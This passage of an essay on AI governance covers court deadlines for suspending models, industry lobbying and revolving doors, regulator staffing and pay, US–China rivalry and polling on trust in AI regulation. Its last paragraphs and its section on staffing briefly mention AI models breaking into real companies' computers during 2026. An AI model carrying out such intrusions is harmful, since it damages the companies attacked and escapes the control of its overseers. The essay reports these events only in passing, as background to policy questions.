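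Courts can therefore restrain a government, but the California judgment came almost six months after the designation. A law on AI could require faster review. When a federal judge issues an emergency order without hearing the other side, the order normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it for a good reason. Congress could apply a similar deadline when an official suspends an AI model.

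### Money and people moving between industry and government

A government might also be too lenient with AI companies. Investors and executives have spent heavily to influence who writes the rules. The political fund Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It opposes strict state laws on AI, and its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

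Companies are therefore funding both supporters and opponents of regulation. Legislators are less likely to hear only from opponents as a result, but donors on both sides have a commercial interest in the details of the rules. A threshold or exemption can be worth billions to one developer and ruin another, and few voters will notice it.

Access to government can matter as much as money. The administration briefed only invited companies on its testing framework, which gave them an advantage over smaller rivals, who did not know what the reviews would involve. Tom Wheeler, quoted by TechCentral, warns that a process limited to the companies solves their problems while "giving governments cover to appear to be doing something".

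People also move between government and AI companies. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the expert group behind *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, has become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. A former Anthropic researcher took charge of CAISI, the federal testing body, in April 2026. Within days, the White House asked him to resign, and some officials thought its feud with Anthropic was the reason, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

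His dismissal removed one possible conflict of interest, but if those officials are right, it also showed future heads of CAISI that they need to please the president. OpenAI's efforts to preserve CAISI's role are also ambiguous. The company might think CAISI does competent work, or it might expect gentler treatment there than from the intelligence agencies.

Fixed terms can protect an official from both kinds of pressure. Members of the European Central Bank's executive board serve eight years and cannot serve again, so they have no reason to please the governments that appointed them. This would be harder to copy in the United States, where the Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that the president could dismiss the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at will. In 2025 Trump removed two members of the Federal Trade Commission before their terms ended. A ban on working for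 a regulated company for a year or two after leaving office would be easier to adopt, though it would discourage some experts from joining.

### Staff, pay and speed

CAISI had too little money and no confirmed director when the Atlantic Council wrote about the shutdown in July. Officials had told it in June to stop publishing its model assessments. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, blamed the lack of preparation on officials who had dismissed the risks and hired no experts. He said the result was an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for approving models, PYMNTS reported.

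The government had some of the competence it needed. CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the new filter was added, and according to Anthropic they found both versions extremely strong. They had also measured how far Chinese models trailed American ones. The argument in June was largely about whether weaker models could do what Fable 5 had done, which CAISI could probably have checked in a few days. The Atlantic Council would let Commerce restrict a model only after CAISI issued a written finding. It also warns that companies may stop sharing information with testers if that information can lead to a ban.

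The EU's AI Office has a clearer legal role, but its staff is also small for its task. Its roughly 125 employees in 2025 worked on the whole AI Act as well as on frontier models. Four months after gaining its enforcement powers, the European Commission was still planning formal investigations of the summer's break-ins. The American government acted three days after Fable 5's launch, on weak evidence and without a published standard. A regulator needs to be able to restrict a model quickly for a short time, then take longer to decide whether the restriction should last.

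Low salaries limit what either government can do. Most American civil servants cannot earn much more than $200,000 a year, a small fraction of what a leading AI researcher can earn at a company. Congress has dealt with a milder version of this problem by letting the main financial regulators set their own, higher pay scales.

Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers. The median time to approve a standard new drug fell from more than two years in 1993 to just over one by 2001. But the fees now pay for most of the FDA's drug reviews, and officials renegotiate them with the industry every five years, which gives companies a chance to ask for easier treatment. An AI regulator could avoid some of this if the law set a permanent levy on large developers.

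Even a protected budget can be cut. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve so that it does not have to ask Congress for funding every year, and the Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024. The next year, Congress cut the maximum the bureau can receive by almost half.

### Governments that race

In September 2026, after the heads of the leading companies backed Amodei's call to pace development, President Trump refused a slowdown. His reason, as quoted in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, was that "whoever wins AI wins". China also rejected the proposal, calling it a "Cold War playbook". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. Amodei's plan partly invited this reading, because democratic countries would agree on standards among themselves before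 approaching China.

The United States and China were both making the argument that companies make when they refuse to slow down alone. Their race may be harder to stop than one between American developers, who all have to obey federal law, because no higher authority can fine either country. Governments may also fear losing a war if they fall behind, which is worse than the financial loss a company faces.

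The June shutdown made other countries warier of depending on the United States. At a summit that month, French president Emmanuel Macron warned that if Washington could suddenly "turn off the switch", it would harm the economies that rely on American AI and the companies that sell it. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that businesses can download Chinese models and run them anywhere, beyond the reach of an American order. The shutdown was meant to keep a dangerous ability from Washington's rivals, but it may therefore have helped Chinese developers find customers.

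Rivalry also affects regulation at home, because the same officials may have to both promote and restrain an industry. In June a Commerce Department spokesman said its staff had worked to "ensure America remains the global leader in AI while safeguarding our security", according to Fortune (2026). A department with both aims has a reason to overlook a problem in an American model if a Chinese rival is close behind. All three main bills in Congress would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department.

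The US government also had to separate these jobs in offshore drilling, as it had in nuclear power. One agency used to lease the seabed to oil companies, collect royalties from them and police their safety. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers in 2010, the government split the agency and gave safety to a separate bureau. Congress could similarly leave AI promotion with the Commerce Department and put the AI regulator elsewhere. This would remove one conflict of interest, but a president determined to win an AI race could still pressure both agencies.

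The best reply to the worry about rivalry is that governments, unlike companies, can make agreements that bind their countries. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other at least as much as the United States and China do now, yet under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles they destroyed almost 2,700 missiles by 1991 and inspected each other's bases. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of cheating. AI models would be much harder to count than missiles, so an early agreement would probably have to cover things both sides can observe, such as large data centres or reports of serious accidents.

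### What the public thinks

Americans are skeptical of both government and companies on AI. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, about six in ten adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and about as many had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. In CBS News polling from around September 2026, nearly two-thirds thought government policy would probably fail to ensure that people use AI appropriately.

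These answers are poor evidence that the public would rather leave AI to the companies. In the Pew survey, more than half worried that regulation would not go far enough, while about a fifth worried that it would go too far. Someone can expect the government to regulate badly and still want it to regulate more. Neither survey included a question about which institution people would trust to stop a dangerous model. Pew conducted its survey in August 2024, before models began breaking into real companies' computers, and opinions may have changed since then.
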